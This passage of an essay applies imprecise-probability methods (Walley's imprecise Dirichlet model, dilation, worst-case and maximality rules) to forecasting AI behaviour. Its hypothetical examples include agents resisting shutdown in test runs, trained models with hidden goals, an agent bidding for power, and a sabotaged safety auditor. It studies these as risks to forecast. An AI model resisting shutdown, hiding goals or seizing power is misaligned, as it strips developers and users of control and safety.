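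Sets also deal with the rescaling problem. No single distribution can be uniform over both a quantity and its inverse, but the set of all distributions is the same whichever of the two the forecaster uses. However, that set gives a range of 0 to 100% for nearly everything. To get a useful range, the forecaster has to leave some distributions out, and the result depends on which. For example, if a forecaster requires only that the average m lies between 0.2 and 0.8, all three priors in the table qualify, but so do others with very different shapes. The probability of a bid with a 10% chance of success then ranges from 0 to 89%, instead of 0.01% to 34% with the three priors alone.

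Weighting the priors by how plausible they are combines them into a single prior, which no longer shows the disagreement among them. With equal weights, for example, the three in the table give a probability of 15% for a bid with a 10% chance of success. Keeping a range instead doesn't fully avoid false precision, since someone who objects to a falsely precise probability can also object to falsely precise limits on a range. The encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires.

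### Walley's model

The statistician Peter Walley found a set of priors for cases where a forecaster doesn't know the possible outcomes. Walley (1996) uses the example of drawing marbles from a bag whose contents are unknown. He argues that conclusions about the next marble should not depend on how anyone divides up the possible colours.

No single prior can satisfy this requirement and also treat all colours alike, as *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains. For the same reason, listing the ten messages separately changed the prediction in the switch-off example.

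Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, starts from priors that work like imaginary observations. Suppose a forecaster acts as if they had already seen s runs of a system, a share t of which were cases of some behaviour. After a cases in n real runs, the probability that the next run is a case is

(a + s t) / (n + s)

Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the probability ranges from

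a / (n + s) to (a + s) / (n + s)

If an agent resists shutdown in 3 of 100 runs and s is 2, the range is 3/102 to 5/102, or 2.9% to 4.9%. With no data, it is 0 to 100%. In Walley's example, one of six marbles drawn is red. Chel Hee Lee's software tutorial gives the range for red on the next draw as 12.5% to 37.5%.

A more traditional rule adds one imaginary observation to every category. If the categories are "resists" and "complies", 3 cases of resistance in 100 runs give a probability of resistance of 4/102, or 3.9%. If the forecaster instead lists ten ways of resisting as separate categories, the rule adds ten imaginary cases of resistance, and the probability rises to 13/111, or 11.7%. Before any runs, splitting the category this way raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

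In Walley's model, the total number of imaginary observations stays at s however many categories there are, so splitting a category only divides its share among the new categories. Because the set of priors already includes every possible way of sharing out the s observations, the range for resistance as a whole stays the same.

The forecaster still has to choose s. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) describes s as the number of real observations needed to halve the width of the range. With s = 2, two observations narrow it from 100 points to 50. If s is close to zero, a single observation makes the forecaster almost certain that all future ones will match it. If s is very large, the forecaster learns almost nothing. The usual suggestions are 1 and 2. One reason to choose at least 1 is that the range then includes the answers given by several standard rules. For 3 cases in 100,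 s = 1 gives a range of 3.0% to 4.0%, which includes the traditional rule's 3.9%.

This makes the model a good way to report test results, but it requires independent runs of the same process, as the 95% bound on rates does. For the goals that training produces, each trained model counts as one run. After one trained model without the bad goal, s = 2 therefore gives a probability of 0 to 67% that the next one will have it.

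The model can also learn too quickly, especially from the absence of cases. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) makes this criticism of s = 2. If a forecaster has some reason to expect cases in 1% of runs, and so fixes t at 0.01, then 30 runs without a case lower the probability to 0.06%, a sixteenth of its earlier value. But if the true rate were 1%, 30 runs without a case would happen 74% of the time, so they hardly justify such a large change. The forecaster can let s vary as well. If s ranges from 2 to 100, the probability after those 30 runs ranges from 0.06% to 0.77%.

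### When evidence leaves the range as wide as before

Walley's range narrows because the model builds in more information than it appears to. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives two future runs at most a 1/3 probability of having different results, so the first run is always informative about the second.

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) considers cases where researchers can't observe the category directly. Suppose a classifier labels each run as resistance or compliance and occasionally mistakes one for the other. The set contains priors with t so close to 1 that practically every agent resists. Under these priors, a "compliance" label is most likely a mistake, even if the classifier has given that label a thousand times. Under priors with t close to 0, the same is true of "resistance" labels. So the range for the probability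 of true resistance on the next run stays at 0 to 100%, however many runs the researchers collect. This is a problem for AI testing because automated classifiers do much of the labelling.

The same thing happens to any forecaster who starts from a range of 0 to 100% for a hypothesis. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by the strength of the evidence, and odds that range from zero to infinity still do after being multiplied by any finite amount. Philosophers call this belief inertia. In the three-motive example, 43 independent passes were ten-to-one evidence against a hidden goal. That evidence lowers a range of 10% to 90% to about 1% to 47%, but it leaves a range of 0 to 100% unchanged.

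Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance will stay there, and advised starting from something slightly less extreme. That seems right for AI goals, because a forecaster whose range of priors includes a 99.9999% probability of a hidden goal will learn little from testing. But the forecaster then has to justify the limits of the range, since the upper limit after testing depends directly on the upper limit before it.

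### White's coin

Evidence can even widen a range of credences, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White gives an example that he thinks discredits imprecise credences. He writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He then paints over the heads and tails markings, so that you can see only the writing, and tosses the coin. It lands with the claim face up.

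Before the toss, your probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads must equal your probability for the claim, which is anywhere from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. White objects that if you knew in advance you would end up with this range whatever you saw, it seems you should have it already, which is absurd for a fair coin.

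The best reply is that the two possible results don't leave you in the same state. A committee member who thought the claim 90% likely will give heads a probability of 90% if the claim lands face up and 10% if the denial does. These average to 50%, as they should, and every other member is consistent in the same way. The ranges look identical only because they leave out which member holds which opinion.

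A safety test can have the same structure. Suppose half of a developer's models are safe, and an automated auditor labels each model "pass" or "fail". The auditor is either always right or, because someone has sabotaged it, always wrong. If a forecaster has no idea which, either label widens their probability that a model is safe from 50% to a range of 0 to 100%. That doesn't seem so strange, because the label's meaning depends entirely on whether the auditor was sabotaged. Even a little information about the auditor makes the label useful. If the probability that the auditor is always right is between 60% and 95%, a pass puts the probability that the model is safe in that same range, and a fail puts it between 5% and 40%.

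Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much broader class of theories also allows people to lose opinions as they gain evidence, so dilation isn't peculiar to sets of probabilities. This makes dilation a weaker reason to prefer some rival theories, but it's still a drawback, because it undermines the standard result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. It also means that a narrow range isn't always a sign of plentiful evidence. For example, the 50% before White's toss came from the symmetry of the coin.

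### Deciding with a range

A developer eventually has to act. Suppose it can release an agent fully, release it to a few users or withhold it, and that the agent's chance of success in a bid for power would be 10%. In some unit of value, a full release gains 1 if the agent doesn't bid and loses 19 if it does. A limited release gains 0.2 or loses 4.8. The three priors give these expected values:

| | Easily satisfied: 0.01% bid | Uniform: 10% bid | Hard to please: 34.4% bid |
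|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1.00 | −1.00 | −5.88 |
| Limited release | 0.20 | −0.30 | −1.52 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

- **Worst case:** choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The developer withholds the agent.
- **E-admissibility**, from the philosopher Isaac Levi: choose any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. This permits a full release or withholding, but not a limited release, which is never best.
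- **Maximality**, which Walley favoured: reject an option only if some other option is better under every prior. This permits all three. A limited release beats withholding under the first prior and beats a full release under the other two.

The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, and it fits a pattern of choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue is consistent with both preferences, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above. The worst-case rule is consistent with both, because the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

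Its weakness is that the most pessimistic prior in the set alone determines the decision, so anyone who wants to stop a release only has to get one extreme prior included. The two permissive rules avoid this but may not rule out any of the developer's options. Defenders of imprecise credences think that is correct, because picking one option when the evidence doesn't favour any would misrepresent the evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley reviewed these rules in a thesis with climate policy in mind and concluded that deciding under such severe uncertainty is "inevitably difficult".

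Elga thinks the difficulty shows that credences should be precise. He imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. In the encyclopedia's version, the first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. The expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so someone with imprecise credences may refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of 5.

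Elga first argued that no reasonable rule for imprecise credences forbids refusing both bets. Others found one that does, and he acknowledged this in a correction. Maximality forbids refusing both if the person applies it to whole plans, because taking both is better under every prior. Someone who considers each bet separately when it is offered can still refuse both and miss the profit. Developers who evaluate safety measures one at a time could similarly reject them all, if each measure is worthwhile only under some priors but together they are worthwhile under every prior.

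For the release decision, the sensitivity analysis is more useful than any of the rules. A full release beats withholding only if the probability of a bid is below 5%. If we start from the uniform prior and gradually make the agent easier to satisfy, the probability falls below 5% once the average m reaches about 0.57. Because such a small change reverses the decision, the developer should not rely on the uniform prior. Before choosing between decision rules, it should look for evidence about what the agent stands to lose, or make failure worse for the agent.

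### Judging someone else's argument

A reader can put the following questions to any argument that predicts an AI's behaviour from ignorance of its goals:

- What behaviour does it predict, and in what situation? Staying switched on is not the same as taking power from people.
- Does "most goals" or "probably" describe a forecaster's ignorance, or how often training produces such agents?
- Does the prediction survive if someone splits an outcome in two, or lets the agent care about its own actions?
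- Does it need only the agent's ranking of outcomes, or also how much better one is than another?
- What range do other defensible priors give, and what is the mildest change that reverses the conclusion?
- What evidence would rule that change out, and does anyone have it?

A good prediction to test is Tarsney's, that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they have good alternatives or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. The prediction is about which position an agent would prefer, not whether it would harm anyone, and it reflects a forecaster's ignorance of the agent's goals rather than the results of training. Dividing outcomes more finely makes little difference to the appeal of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything can bring about the new outcomes too. But Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are divided finely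 enough.

If the agent might fail, the sizes of its utilities matter as well as their order. In the model of a bid for power, "most" is right under all three priors if the chance of success is 90%, and wrong under all three if it is 10%. Even at 90%, the conclusion reverses if the status quo is worth almost 0.9 to the average agent, which is one of the exceptions Tarsney makes. The relevant evidence is how well the agent could do without power and what would happen to it if it failed. The prediction holds up well as he words it, but without the exceptions it depends heavily on the prior.
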